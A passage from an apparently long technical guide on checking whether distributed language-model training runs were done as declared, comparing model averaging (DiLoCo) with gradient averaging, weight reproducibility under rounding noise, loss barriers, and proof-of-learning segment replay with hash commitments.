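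Here μ and L are the smallest and largest curvatures on any worker, and χ compares the progress per round in the steepest and flattest directions. For the example with K = 10, χ is 1.49, the bound is 0.617, and the actual shift is 0.605. Wang discloses that an AI system contributed substantially to the proofs and that no independent expert has certified them. However, the formula agrees with direct calculation for every row of the table of limits above.

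Other bounds are looser. Charles and Konečný use the radius of the workers' optima instead of ζ*. Their bound gives 0.69 for a model with one weight, but the version that holds for any number of weights gives 2.77. A simpler bound from Patel and colleagues multiplies the spread of the optima by the spread of the curvatures and divides by μ. For very long rounds in the example, the true shift is 1, but this bound allows 4.47, which is more than the distance between the two workers' optima.

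The declared run supplies η, K, M and R, but the other constants have to come from the data:

| Constant | Can a checker obtain it? |
|---|---|
| σ | Yes, at any checkpoint, by comparing minibatch gradients |
| L and μ | For linear regression, from each worker's inputs. Not for neural networks, which have no positive μ |
| τ | Only in part, because measurements at some weights can miss a larger difference elsewhere |
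| ζ* | Only with the pooled optimum, which the checker doesn't know |

Wang notes that ζ* is hard to compute because it depends on gradients at an unknown point. If the loss is strongly convex, the distance from any weights w to w* is at most ‖∇F(w)‖/μ, so a checker with access to all the data can bound it in one pass, without ζ*, τ or K. In the example, the average loss has gradient −1.21 and curvature 2 at w = 2.39, so the bound is 1.21/2 = 0.605, which equals the exact distance. In federated training, though, the data usually stay with the workers, so the checker would have to trust the gradients they report.

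Even with every constant known, the test detects a false data partition in only one direction. Suppose there are four examples, two with A's loss and two with B's. If each worker holds one of each kind and uses both in every step, the workers have identical losses and the run converges to 3 for any K. If the trainer declares this mixed partition but sorts the examples by kind, the run converges to 2.39. The checker rejects this result because the declared partition has ζ* = 0, which allows no shift from 3. If the trainer instead declares the sorted partition but uses the mixed one, the run ends at exactly 3 and passes, because the bound for the sorted partition allows any result within 0.617 of 3.

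A run on false data can also pass a test based on distance from the optimum, and can even score better than an honest run. Suppose the trainer declares the original two workers but secretly changes B's data so that B's optimum is 5 instead of 4. Model averaging with K = 10 then settles at 2.99, much closer to the declared optimum of 3 than the honest run's 2.39.

The limit formula is a stricter test than any bound. It predicts 2.39 for the declared sorted partition, which rules out both 3 and 2.99. But the checker needs to know each worker's curvature and optimum, and the run must use exact gradients and last long enough to settle. No such formula is available for other losses, so the checker has to compute the declared local steps on each worker's declared data.

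## Compare the theory with measured training runs

The bounds in the previous two sections don't cover language models, so only experiments can show how much model averaging and gradient averaging differ when training them. The most informative experiments have a matched baseline, meaning a gradient-averaging run with the same model, data and number of tokens. Some of the best-known distributed runs were done without a matched baseline.

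### The first DiLoCo comparison

In 2023, Douillard and colleagues compared DiLoCo with three other ways to continue training a 150-million-parameter model that had already trained for 24,000 steps. DiLoCo used 8 workers and 500 local steps per round. The team reported perplexity, the exponential of the loss, and the last column converts it back to loss.

| Procedure | Successive updates | Tokens | Perplexity | Loss |
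|---|---|---|---|---|
| One worker alone | 64,000 | 34 billion | 16.23 | 2.787 |
| Gradient averaging, 8 times the minibatch | 64,000 | 268 billion | 15.30 | 2.728 |
| DiLoCo, 8 workers | 64,000 on each worker | 268 billion | 15.02 | 2.709 |
| One worker, 8 times the steps | 512,000 | 268 billion | 14.72 | 2.689 |

DiLoCo did better than gradient averaging but worse than the long sequential run. This reverses the order in the earlier convex example, where model averaging had a worse guarantee than gradient averaging. Those guarantees are upper bounds and don't cover outer momentum, so this result doesn't contradict the theory.

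Loss increased with K, the number of local steps per round, as the theory predicts. Perplexity was 2.9% higher with K = 1,000 than with K = 50, which adds about 0.029 to the loss. In the convex bound, the drift term grows with the cube root of K if the total number of steps is fixed, so the same change in K would multiply that term by 2.7.

### One worker is a different experiment

Charles and colleagues made a more careful comparison in 2025. For every model size up to 2.4 billion parameters, they searched for the best learning rate and minibatch size for each method, and for DiLoCo's best outer learning rate. They used K = 30 and about 20 training tokens per parameter. For two larger models, they extrapolated the settings from the smaller ones. These are some of the losses they measured:

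| Parameters | Tokens | Gradient averaging | DiLoCo, M = 1 | M = 2 | M = 4 | M = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 million | 1.8 billion | 3.167 | 3.162 | 3.182 | 3.213 | 3.265 |
| 335 million | 6.6 billion | 2.784 | 2.777 | 2.788 | 2.808 | 2.841 |
| 1.3 billion | 26 billion | 2.460 | 2.451 | 2.464 | 2.472 | 2.493 |
| 2.4 billion | 48 billion | 2.326 | 2.317 | 2.323 | 2.332 | 2.351 |
| 4 billion | 80 billion | 2.224 | 2.219 | 2.220 | 2.230 | – |
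| 10 billion | 200 billion | 2.090 | 2.086 | 2.086 | 2.096 | – |

The one-worker column shows ordinary training with an extra momentum step every 30 updates, a variant of the Lookahead optimizer, with no model averaging. Its loss was lower than gradient averaging's at every size. Someone who reads that "DiLoCo outperforms standard training" could easily assume this result also holds for several workers. With two workers, DiLoCo had a higher loss up to 1.3 billion parameters and a slightly lower one from 2.4 billion. With four or eight workers, its loss was higher at every size tested.

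One-worker DiLoCo is also the better baseline for isolating the effect of averaging, because it uses outer momentum, as the multi-worker runs do. Adding workers never lowered the loss. At 2.4 billion parameters, going from one worker to eight raised it from 2.317 to 2.351. *High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a simplified case in which the inner and outer optimizers are both plain SGD. In that case, one worker can do better than SGD, but splitting the same total minibatch among several workers adds noise and brings no further benefit.

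The gap between DiLoCo and gradient averaging narrowed as models grew, but it may not keep narrowing. With four workers, it fell from 2.0% at 35 million parameters to 0.3% at 2.4 billion, and it was still about 0.3% at 4 and 10 billion. The extrapolated settings may partly explain why it stopped falling.

Charles and colleagues also fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict the loss from the number of parameters N. Their simplest fits are 18.129 × N^−0.0953 for gradient averaging and 19.762 × N^−0.0992 for DiLoCo with four workers. By these formulas, the two methods should reach the same loss at about 4 billion parameters, but they didn't. The gradient averaging formula also predicts a loss of 2.02 at 10 billion parameters, where the measured loss was 2.090. That error is seven times the largest difference between methods at that size, so a checker can't use such a formula to tell from the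 final loss which method a trainer used.

The ranking also depends on minibatch size. Gradient averaging got worse quickly as minibatches grew, while DiLoCo changed little, so with large enough minibatches DiLoCo had the lower loss even with eight workers. The table gives each method's loss at its own best minibatch size. But in the 2023 experiment, gradient averaging used minibatches of 4.2 million tokens to train a small model, which may be why DiLoCo with eight workers did better.

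In separate tests with K between 1 and 300, K = 1 gave the highest loss. This setting differs from gradient averaging because DiLoCo still applies outer momentum after every AdamW step. Above K = 1, loss rose with K, but less for larger models. The best outer learning rate increased with both M and K. The increase with M fits the earlier expansion, where averaging shortens each round's movement and a larger outer step compensates.

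### Later runs, with and without a baseline

DiLoCo has done worse in tests with more workers. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) tested up to 128 workers with K = 30. Gradient averaging reached losses of 2.881 at 178 million parameters and 2.633 at 512 million. At the smaller size, every low-communication method fell further behind gradient averaging as the number of workers grew. *Pseudo-Asynchronous Local SGD* trained a 125-million-parameter model on short stories with 8 workers and K = 16, and DiLoCo never reached a target loss that gradient averaging reached.

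Three other projects tested their models on benchmarks. In *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025) trained a small open-source chat model with both methods. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* compares an asynchronous variant of DiLoCo with gradient averaging. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe a model that anyone with suitable hardware could help train over the internet, and compare it with INTELLECT-1, an earlier model trained over the internet.

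| Run | Parameters | M | K | Tokens | Matched baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nanochat | 550 million | 8 | 100 | Equal for both methods | Yes |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, dense | 2, 5 and 9 billion | 8 | 24 | 26, 72 and 141 billion | Yes |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, mixture of experts | 2.8 and 3.8 billion active | 8 | 24 | 170 and 233 billion | Yes |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Up to 14 | 100 | 1 trillion | No |
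| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 16.9 on average | 30 | 1.1 trillion | No |

In the nanochat experiment, DiLoCo's loss was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than gradient averaging's. This gap is three to four times the 0.045 that Charles and colleagues measured for a model of the same size with eight workers, although Acker and colleagues consider it in line with earlier work. The nanochat run had longer rounds, used a second inner optimizer (Muon) alongside AdamW, and reused settings from earlier studies. Acker and colleagues also name Nesterov momentum as the outer optimizer but give the formula for ordinary momentum, so a checker couldn't tell from the text alone which procedure to repeat.

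Decoupled DiLoCo matched its baselines much more closely. After a longer run of 1 trillion tokens, its 5-billion-parameter model averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, against 70.1 for gradient averaging. On tests with images, the scores were 58.8 and 58.7 respectively. The system averages the lengths and directions of the workers' updates separately, which the team says helps when there are many workers, so these results don't show how well plain averaging of the updates would work.

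Nobody trained a second Covenant-72B with gradient averaging. Lidin and colleagues instead compare it with two conventionally trained models of similar size, K2 and Llama 2 70B, and acknowledge that the comparison isn't fully controlled. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Covenant-72B scored 67.1, ahead of K2 (65.5) and Llama 2 (65.6). On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, it scored 80.6, behind K2 (82.9) and Llama 2 (84.3). But K2 trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 2 on 2 trillion, from different sources, and Covenant-72B finished its training on a special mixture that included instructions, code and mathematics. The run shows that model averaging with heavily compressed updates can train a capable model of this size, but not how much the method raises or lowers the model's quality.

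The Covenant team also changed the settings during the run. It held the inner learning rate constant for 13,500 steps because fewer participants than expected had joined, and later cut the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65 when the loss stopped improving. Anyone repeating the run would need a record of both decisions.

INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7 on MMLU, while Llama 2 7B, a smaller model trained on twice as many tokens, scored 41.7. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) notes that early models of about this size trained over the internet did worse than similar conventionally trained ones. It considers it unclear how much this shows about the method's potential, since the projects mainly aimed to prove that such training was feasible.

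### When the workers' data differ in kind

The convex theory predicts that model averaging settles away from the pooled optimum when workers hold different data. Douillard and colleagues tested this by sorting web text into clusters of similar content and giving each worker its own cluster. They compared the final perplexity with that of workers whose data came from one shuffled pool:

| Data | 4 workers | 8 workers | 16 workers | 64 workers |
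|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 15.23 | 15.08 | 15.02 | 14.95 |
| Sorted | 15.18 | 15.02 | 14.91 | 14.96 |

Training with shuffled data progressed faster at first, but by the end sorting had made almost no difference. This is consistent with the theory, because the shift vanishes if the workers share an optimum, and a large network may fit all the clusters well with nearly the same weights. The test was also fairly mild, since all the text came from one web collection and every worker started from a model already trained on all of it. Results could differ for workers with different languages or private records.

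Each added worker ran its own steps on its own data, so the table doesn't show that more workers are better for a fixed amount of computation. Going from 8 workers to 64 multiplied the computation by eight but lowered the sorted-data perplexity by only 0.06.

### Why model averaging can generalize better

Model averaging sometimes does better than gradient averaging on new data because it takes a different path during training. In *Why (and When) Does Local SGD Generalize Better than SGD?*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2023) study late training, when the weights have reached a valley of connected minima. The average gradient there is close to zero, so noise causes most of the movement. The weights partly diffuse at random and partly drift steadily along the valley, typically towards places where the loss surface is flatter.

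The two-weight network from the section on shared data shows how this works. It is correct whenever ab = 1, and the curvature across that valley is a² + b², which is lowest where a = b. Suppose the training labels contain random errors, and let r be the difference between the network's output and a noisy label. One SGD step changes a to a − ηrb and b to b − ηra, so

(new a)² − (new b)² = (1 − η²r²)(a² − b²).

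As long as ηr is small, an error in either direction brings a and b closer together, and the weights drift to a flatter part of the valley.

Gradient averaging uses the mean of M errors, and the square of that mean is typically M times smaller than the square of a single error, so the drift is M times slower. In model averaging, each worker drifts as fast as it would alone until the weights are averaged. Averaging undoes some of this drift, and with K = 1 it undoes exactly enough to match gradient averaging. As K increases, the amount undone soon stops growing, but the workers keep drifting. For a = 2, b = 0.5, η = 0.1, M = 8 and small label errors, the drift with K = 10 is about seven times as fast as with gradient averaging.

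Gu and colleagues derive the general version with a stochastic differential equation, which describes training as continuous movement with random noise. More local steps strengthen the drift and leave the diffusion unchanged. That the stronger drift improves accuracy on new data is their hypothesis, and their experiments support it under three conditions:

- The learning rate is small. At a high rate, model averaging had trouble reducing the loss at all.
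- Training continues for long enough. In the first few passes over the data, model averaging did worse than SGD.
- K suits the learning rate. Smaller rates generally need more local steps, and too many can reduce accuracy.

The gains were measured on image models first trained with ordinary SGD, using the learning rate that worked best for SGD. Test accuracy rose by 1.1% on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, with K = 750, and by 0.3% on the larger ImageNet with K = 26.

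These models see each image many times, while many language models see most of their data only once and may never spend long in such a valley. The closest test on language models is *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), which trains on the same text repeatedly. There, DiLoCo improved HellaSwag accuracy by about 1.7–3.1% over the stronger of the baselines that took the same number of optimizer steps. A drift towards flatter solutions might produce this gain, but outer momentum could also explain it.

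### Whether benchmark scores follow the loss

DiLoCo had both lower loss and higher benchmark accuracy in virtually all settings of the one-worker experiments by Charles and colleagues. In the nanochat experiment, gradient averaging did better on both measures. After fine-tuning, the gradient-averaging model answered 33.0% of MMLU questions correctly and the DiLoCo model 24.7%, about what guessing among four answers would give. When Acker and colleagues used gradient averaging for all later training stages of the DiLoCo model, it still scored only 24.5%.

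They suggest that the workers' internal representations drifted apart during the local steps, so that averaging produced a model with incoherent features. But they didn't measure the representations, and the DiLoCo model already had a clearly higher loss before fine-tuning. In Charles and colleagues' data, a loss gap of 0.15 to 0.20 is roughly the difference between a 550-million-parameter model and one half its size. The experiment therefore doesn't show that two models with equal loss can have different abilities.

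The Decoupled DiLoCo team gave three 5-billion-parameter models identical further training after 1 trillion tokens of pretraining. Their scores had been nearly equal before it:

| Pretraining | Text average before | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | GSM8K (mathematics) | HumanEval (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient averaging | 70.1 | 21.4 | 23.8 | 22.0 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 69.8 | 18.6 | 35.4 | 22.6 |
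| Decoupled DiLoCo with simulated hardware failures | 69.8 | 18.3 | 28.7 | 22.0 |

The first two models differ by 11.6 points in mathematics, although their earlier averages differ by only 0.3. The method may not be the cause, because the two DiLoCo models also differ from each other by 6.7 points. Separating the effect of the method from chance would require training several models with each method, using different seeds.

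### Equal loss and equal behaviour

Models with equal loss can have very different weights, as noted earlier, and can make their mistakes on different parts of the test text. No published study appears to compare the predictions or internal representations of language models trained with gradient averaging to those of models trained with model averaging. Such a study would also need to compare models that differ only in their seed, since those disagree to some extent too.

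The nearest measurements compare workers within a single run. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tests variants in which workers don't all return to the same weights after each exchange. It records the distance between workers' weights and the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their outputs, which measures how much their next-token probabilities differ. In two runs with 8 workers and K = 500, the divergence was 0.26 in both, although the distance between weights was 407 in one and 202 in the other.

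A checker can therefore use a matching loss as evidence of the model's quality on the test text, but not of the training method. If a trainer declared gradient averaging for the 10-billion-parameter model of Charles and colleagues but ran DiLoCo on two workers, the loss would be 2.086 instead of 2.090, which would look like a small improvement.

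## Decide whether final weights can be compared

Comparing final weights is a stricter test than comparing losses, but an honest trainer can fail it over a whole neural-network run. Rounding differences grow during training, so the same declared run can produce very different weights on different chips. The comparison is reliable if the arithmetic repeats bit for bit, if the loss is convex, or if the two runs started recently from the same checkpoint.

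### How a small error grows

Suppose two runs have the same starting weights, data, seeds and settings, but at every step rounding changes the gradient in one of them by at most ε. Let δ_t be the distance between their weights after t steps. The next step stretches or shrinks this gap by a factor of at most ρ and adds a new error of at most ηε:

δ_{t+1} ≤ ρ δ_t + ηε.

The runs start together, so after T steps

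δ_T ≤ ηε (1 + ρ + ρ² + ... + ρ^(T−1)).

The values of ρ come from Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, who used a recursion of this kind to compare two runs whose datasets differ in one example. Replacing their limit on the effect of that example with ηε gives three bounds:

| Loss on every minibatch | Condition on η | ρ | Bound on δ_T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth and strongly convex | η ≤ 1/L | 1 − ημ | ε/μ |
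| Smooth and convex | η ≤ 2/L | 1 | ηεT |
| Smooth | None | 1 + ηL | (ε/L)((1 + ηL)^T − 1) |

As before, L is the smoothness and μ the strong convexity. A gradient step of size η multiplies the gap between two runs along a direction of curvature h by about 1 − ηh. Positive curvature shrinks the gap unless the steps are so large that they overshoot, which is why the convex cases limit η. Negative curvature, as on a hilltop, widens the gap.

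The strongly convex case requires the loss on each minibatch to be strongly convex, not just the average loss. In linear regression with many weights, the loss on a small minibatch is flat in some directions, so it isn't strongly convex. Hardt and colleagues obtain strong convexity by adding a penalty of ½μ‖w‖² to the loss, which has the same effect as weight decay.

The table below gives the bounds on the distance for η = 0.01, L = 1, μ = 0.1 and ε = 10⁻⁸. The strongly convex column uses the full sum, which approaches ε/μ.

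| Steps T | Strongly convex | Convex | Non-convex | (1 + ηL)^T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 21,000 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 × 10³⁵ | 1.6 × 10⁴³ |

The non-convex bound is useful for 100 steps but not for 10,000. If no gradient is longer than 1, each run moves at most ηT in T steps, so two runs from the same start can end at most 2ηT apart, whatever data they used. The non-convex bound exceeds that limit after about 2,200 steps and adds no information beyond that point.

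A falling learning rate slows the growth, because the factor is at most the exponential of L times the sum of the learning rates. A cosine schedule that falls to zero halves this sum, which reduces the factor in the example from 10⁴³ to about 4 × 10²¹. That is still too large to be useful. If the learning rate falls as fast as c/t, the growth is a power of T instead of an exponential, but few language-model runs use this schedule.

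The same bounds cover model averaging with T = KR, because the distance between two averages is at most the average distance between corresponding workers' weights. They don't cover DiLoCo, because AdamW takes different steps from SGD, and an outer learning rate above 1 or outer momentum can widen the gap at the end of a round.

### Exponential growth stops somewhere

A better proof can't remove the exponential in general. *Stability of SGD* (2021) proves an exponential lower bound for constant learning rates on non-convex losses, and concludes that any improvement needs extra assumptions about the loss or the data.

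The loss (w² − 1)², used earlier to show how averaging can fail, also shows how two runs can separate. Suppose rounding puts the runs on either side of the local maximum at w = 0, one at 10⁻⁸ and the other at −10⁻⁸, and the learning rate is η = 0.01. The gap grows by about 4% per step at first, so after 100 steps it is still only about a millionth. After 600 steps, one run is at 1 and the other is at −1. The gap then stays at 2 because each run has reached a different minimum.

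Researchers who treat training as a dynamical system measure the early stage with a Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which nearby trajectories separate. *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026) describes small networks in which this exponent is positive, a sign of chaos, over a range of learning rates. *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training* (2024) notes that two networks start a finite distance apart, so their separation reaches its full size in finite time. An exponential fitted to the first steps therefore doesn't predict their final distance.

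### One changed bit

Summers and Dinneen (2021) gave the standard demonstration for real networks in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*. They trained a 14-layer image network on CIFAR-10 twice with every source of randomness fixed. The only difference between the runs was one initial weight, changed by the smallest amount that 32-bit arithmetic allows. The two networks' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass over the data and by 10.42 after three. At the end of training they were almost equal again, at 90.0% and 90.12%.

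With minibatches of 512 images, three passes take only about 290 steps. A factor of 1.01 per step would multiply an error by 18, far too little to make a change in the tenth decimal place visible. ηL = 0.01 is therefore too low for this network, and a checker can't assume that a segment of a few hundred steps is short.

Summers and Dinneen then trained 100 networks for each source of randomness. Two networks that differed in one starting bit disagreed on 10.6% of test images, while networks that differed in everything, including their initial weights and data order, disagreed on 10.7%. Small language models behaved the same way. When a linear model's starting point was changed by one bit, its whole training path stayed close to the original and no test prediction changed, which is consistent with the convex bounds. Adding a single hidden layer made training unstable again.

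In *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) fixed all the seeds so that only the hardware and software added noise. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, accuracy averaged 76.60% with a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points, compared with 76.58% and 0.10 when the seeds varied too. The final weights and individual predictions still differed considerably from run to run. Unlike Summers and Dinneen, Zhuang and colleagues found that hardware and software noise made models differ less than changing the seeds did.

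Later work supports the main result. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) reports that 1,000 short training runs of a small graph network produced 1,000 different sets of weights, even though all the runs used the same kind of hardware and had no random seeds to vary. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that models trained on different types of graphics chip can have similar accuracy but make very different predictions.

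*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured how much the loss varies across sets of five language models with 300 million parameters each. The standard deviation was 0.0076 when only the initial weights differed, 0.0072 when only the data order differed, and 0.0082 when both did. The loss gap of 0.004 between gradient averaging and two-worker DiLoCo at 10 billion parameters is about half these standard deviations, although the spread may be smaller for bigger models. According to *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, much of the variation in accuracy between repeated image-model runs comes from the particular test set, and the runs perform almost equally on the wider population of images. A checker should therefore expect unrelated runs of a good procedure to have nearly equal accuracy.

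### Reordered neurons and loss barriers

A large distance between weights doesn't always mean that two networks do different things, because swapping hidden units changes the weights but not the outputs. Take a network with two hidden units,

output = ReLU(u₁x) + ReLU(u₂x),

where ReLU returns its input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. With u₁ = 1 and u₂ = −1, the output is the absolute value of x. Swapping the units gives u₁ = −1 and u₂ = 1. The sum has the same two terms in a different order, but the weights have moved by a distance of 2.83. A hidden layer of only 10 units has 3,628,800 such orderings.

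The average of the two networks in the example has u₁ = u₂ = 0 and always outputs 0. Researchers use this kind of failure to measure whether two networks are in the same valley of the loss surface. They evaluate the loss at points on the straight line between the weights w and w′, and call the largest excess over the endpoints the loss barrier:

barrier = max over α of [F(αw + (1 − α)w′) − αF(w) − (1 − α)F(w′)], with α between 0 and 1.

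With data x = 1 and x = −1 and squared-error loss, the barrier in the example is 1. A barrier of zero means the loss never rises above a straight line between its values at the two endpoints. Two networks can have a high barrier simply because their units are in a different order, so some comparisons first reorder one network's units to bring its weights as close as possible to the other's.

### One perturbation, then identical training

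The most detailed sensitivity tests are by Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*. Their procedure removes every difference between two runs except one:

1. Train a network for t steps.
2. Copy it and add a small perturbation to the copy's weights.
3. Train both with the same data order, the same random choices and deterministic arithmetic.
4. Compare the finished networks by weight distance, by loss barrier with and without reordering, and by how similarly their last hidden layers represent the same images.

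Without a perturbation, the two copies ended up identical. In the main test, which trained a 20-layer image network on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps, perturbing the initial weights by 0.01% of their size led to a large barrier between the copies. A change to a single weight, well below the noise that hardware normally adds, was enough. Reordering the units didn't lower the barriers, and the hidden layers differed too, so the runs had probably learned different functions rather than the same function with its units in a different order. A better reordering method might still find a match.

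Later perturbations mattered much less. Barriers were already significantly lower when the perturbation came 125 steps into training, which is 0.5% of the way through. Halfway through, only very large perturbations, 10% of the size of the initial weights, produced any barrier. The simple theory doesn't explain such a sharp drop. Under that theory, an error at step s grows by a factor of at most (1 + ηL)^(T−s), so with ηL = 0.01, a delay of 125 steps reduces this bound only by a factor of about 3.5.

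The distance and the barrier also did not grow exponentially over training, although a linear approximation of the dynamics predicts that they would. Their curves were nearly the same for all perturbation sizes. Rapid early growth that soon reaches a limit would produce this pattern, but Kwok and colleagues do not establish the mechanism.

Training was more stable with a longer warm-up, in which the learning rate rises more slowly at the start, and with a wider and shallower network. Even together, these changes did not remove the instability at initialization. Training was less stable with Adam than with SGD. The paper's main text says that larger minibatches improve stability, but its appendix says that they raise the barriers, so it is unclear whether adding workers to a gradient-averaging run makes the run easier or harder to reproduce.

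Summers and Dinneen found that delaying the noise helped less. They kept runs identical for the first 50 of 500 passes, and final accuracy still varied almost as much as when the runs differed from the start. But their noise continued until the end of training, whereas Kwok and colleagues applied a single perturbation. Rounding differences between two types of chip also continue throughout training, so a checker's situation is closer to Summers and Dinneen's 2021 experiment.

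### Pre-trained models

Fine-tuning image networks from pre-trained weights removes the loss barrier between runs, but not the distance between their final weights. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 after long pre-training and perturbed it near the start. The barrier was 0.00 both for a perturbation of 0.001% and for one a thousand times larger. The final distances were 39.4 and 40.4, so a checker who saw only the distances could hardly tell the two perturbations apart.

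More pre-training doesn't always make fine-tuning more stable. On two of five language tasks, the BERT models with the most pre-training had the highest barriers after fine-tuning. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo, a language model with about a billion parameters, on mathematics problems, it also became less stable with longer pre-training. Among the fine-tuned BERT models, distance and barrier had little or no correlation.

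### One changed training example

A checker also needs to know whether the comparison detects a change in the data. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, trained 32 copies of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, using eight seeds. For each seed, they left one run unchanged and replaced a single row of text in each of the other three at step 200 out of 9,536. Each minibatch had 256 rows, so the change affected one row in about 2.4 million. They confirmed with hashes that the runs for each seed had identical weights just before the change.

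The distance between the final weights and those of the unchanged run was 44.1% of the distance between two runs with different seeds, but the loss barrier was only 3.0% of the barrier between seeds. The true gap between these percentages is probably larger, because runs with different seeds compute nearly the same function with their internal features arranged differently, which inflates the distance between them.

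A difference in the final weights therefore shows that something changed, but not how much it mattered. Speck and Shepard didn't test rounding noise by itself. If Summers and Dinneen's result also holds for GPT-2, rounding would move the weights about as far as the changed row did. A checker then couldn't use the weights to tell an honest run on other hardware from a run with altered data.

Testing what the model had learned wouldn't have exposed the change either. Fifty steps after the models trained on a new passage of normal prose, their loss on it was about 0.04 lower for every seed. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect this difference. A trainer who inserts a passage repeatedly or near the end of the run may leave clearer traces.

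### Choosing what to compare

| Comparison | When it is informative | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Identical bits | At any stage, if the arithmetic is reproducible | The cause or importance of a mismatch |
| Weight distance, convex loss | At any stage, if the conditions on η hold and ε is known | Whether a change smaller than the bound took place |
| Weight distance, neural network | After a short segment from a shared checkpoint | Anything about a whole run, unless the distance is close to zero |
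| Loss barrier | At the end of a run, for its starting weights and early training | Which data the trainer used later |
| Loss or accuracy | At the end of a run, for the quality of the model | How the trainer produced it |

If two long runs end with very similar weights, that is still strong evidence that the runs are related, because unrelated runs don't reach nearly the same weights by chance. A large distance between the final weights is evidence of cheating only if the arithmetic was reproducible.

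The barrier has a similar limitation. A low barrier between two models trained from scratch suggests that they shared their initial weights and first steps. But Kwok and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which copies made after the unstable early phase, then trained on different data orders, also ended without a barrier. A trainer could therefore follow the declared run through that phase, depart from it, and still get a low barrier. A high barrier doesn't prove cheating either, because rounding differences during the first steps may be enough to cause one.

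If a neural network's training arithmetic isn't reproducible, the checker has to compare weights during the run, one segment at a time. Each segment should start from a checkpoint that both sides accept and end before rounding differences grow as large as the changes the checker wants to detect. The first few hundred steps need the shortest segments, or exact arithmetic, because a single-bit difference during those steps can change the outcome.

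## Replay short segments within a tolerance

A checker can test parts of a training run by replaying them from saved checkpoints and treating small differences as rounding error. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced this idea so that model owners could prove they had done the training, and so that anyone who hands training to other machines could check the work.

### From declaration to decision

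The procedure has seven steps:

1. The trainer and the checker fix the declared run, the segment length and the tolerance.
2. During training, the trainer saves a checkpoint at every segment boundary and records which examples went into each minibatch.
3. The trainer publishes a commitment to all the checkpoints and to the data order.
4. Only then does a random draw choose which segments the checker will replay.
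5. For each of these, the trainer hands over the first and last checkpoints and the data. The checker confirms that they match the commitment.
6. The checker runs the declared steps from the first checkpoint.
7. The checker measures how far the result is from the claimed last checkpoint, and rejects the run if any segment exceeds the tolerance.

The commitment can be very short. A hash function turns any file into a short fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same fingerprint. To build a Merkle tree, the trainer hashes every checkpoint, then hashes the fingerprints in pairs, and repeats until one value, the root, remains. Publishing the root commits the trainer to every checkpoint. To prove later that one of 10,000 checkpoints belongs to the tree, the trainer reveals it along with 14 hashes.

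The segments to check must be drawn after the trainer commits, because a trainer who knew the draw could compute only those segments honestly. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a protocol for checking outsourced fine-tuning, derives the draw from the commitments and a public random value released later. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), a framework for scientific collaborations, has the trainer commit at the end of each epoch (one pass over the data). The trainer can then delete most of that epoch's checkpoints, which cuts storage by a factor of 5 to 17. But if the total number of draws is fixed and each epoch's draws become public immediately, a trainer who has seen them all knows that nobody will check the rest of the run. Nguyen and colleagues suggest drawing each segment independently with a fixed probability, so that earlier draws give no information about later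 ones.

The segments must also form one continuous run. Each segment's last checkpoint has to be the next segment's first, and the run's final checkpoint has to be the delivered model. Otherwise a trainer could submit segments from one run and a model from another. OVIG prevents this by committing each boundary checkpoint only once, while Nguyen and colleagues leave the check to a later version of SciCheck.

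The starting weights need a separate check. If they were random, Jia and colleagues use a statistical test to check whether each layer's values fit the declared distribution. If they came from an existing model, that model needs its own proof-of-learning, which may in turn depend on an earlier one.

In the original proof-of-learning, the checker replays the segments with the largest weight changes in each epoch, because Jia and colleagues expected forged records to contain unusually large jumps. Unlike random selection, this rule gives no known probability of finding a false segment elsewhere in the run. Nguyen and colleagues note that false records have since passed early versions of proof-of-learning while taking less computation to produce than honest training.

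Replaying a small share of the steps can expose most of a private dataset. Jia and colleagues calculate that a checker who replays a fraction f of each of E epochs sees, on average, 1 − (1 − f)^E of the data. Replaying 1% of each of 200 epochs would therefore expose about 87% of the data. If a language model were trained on each text only once, replaying 1% of the training would expose only 1%.

### Setting the tolerance

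The tolerance has to be larger than the differences that honest hardware produces and smaller than the deviations the checker wants to catch. For the upper end, Jia and colleagues use the distance between two models that independent parties trained from different random weights. They measured honest differences as a fraction of that distance for two image networks, each trained for 78,000 steps:

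| Network | One step | Whole run | Whole run with PyTorch's deterministic setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 0.001 | 0.955 | 0.569 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.002 | 0.815 | 0.816 |

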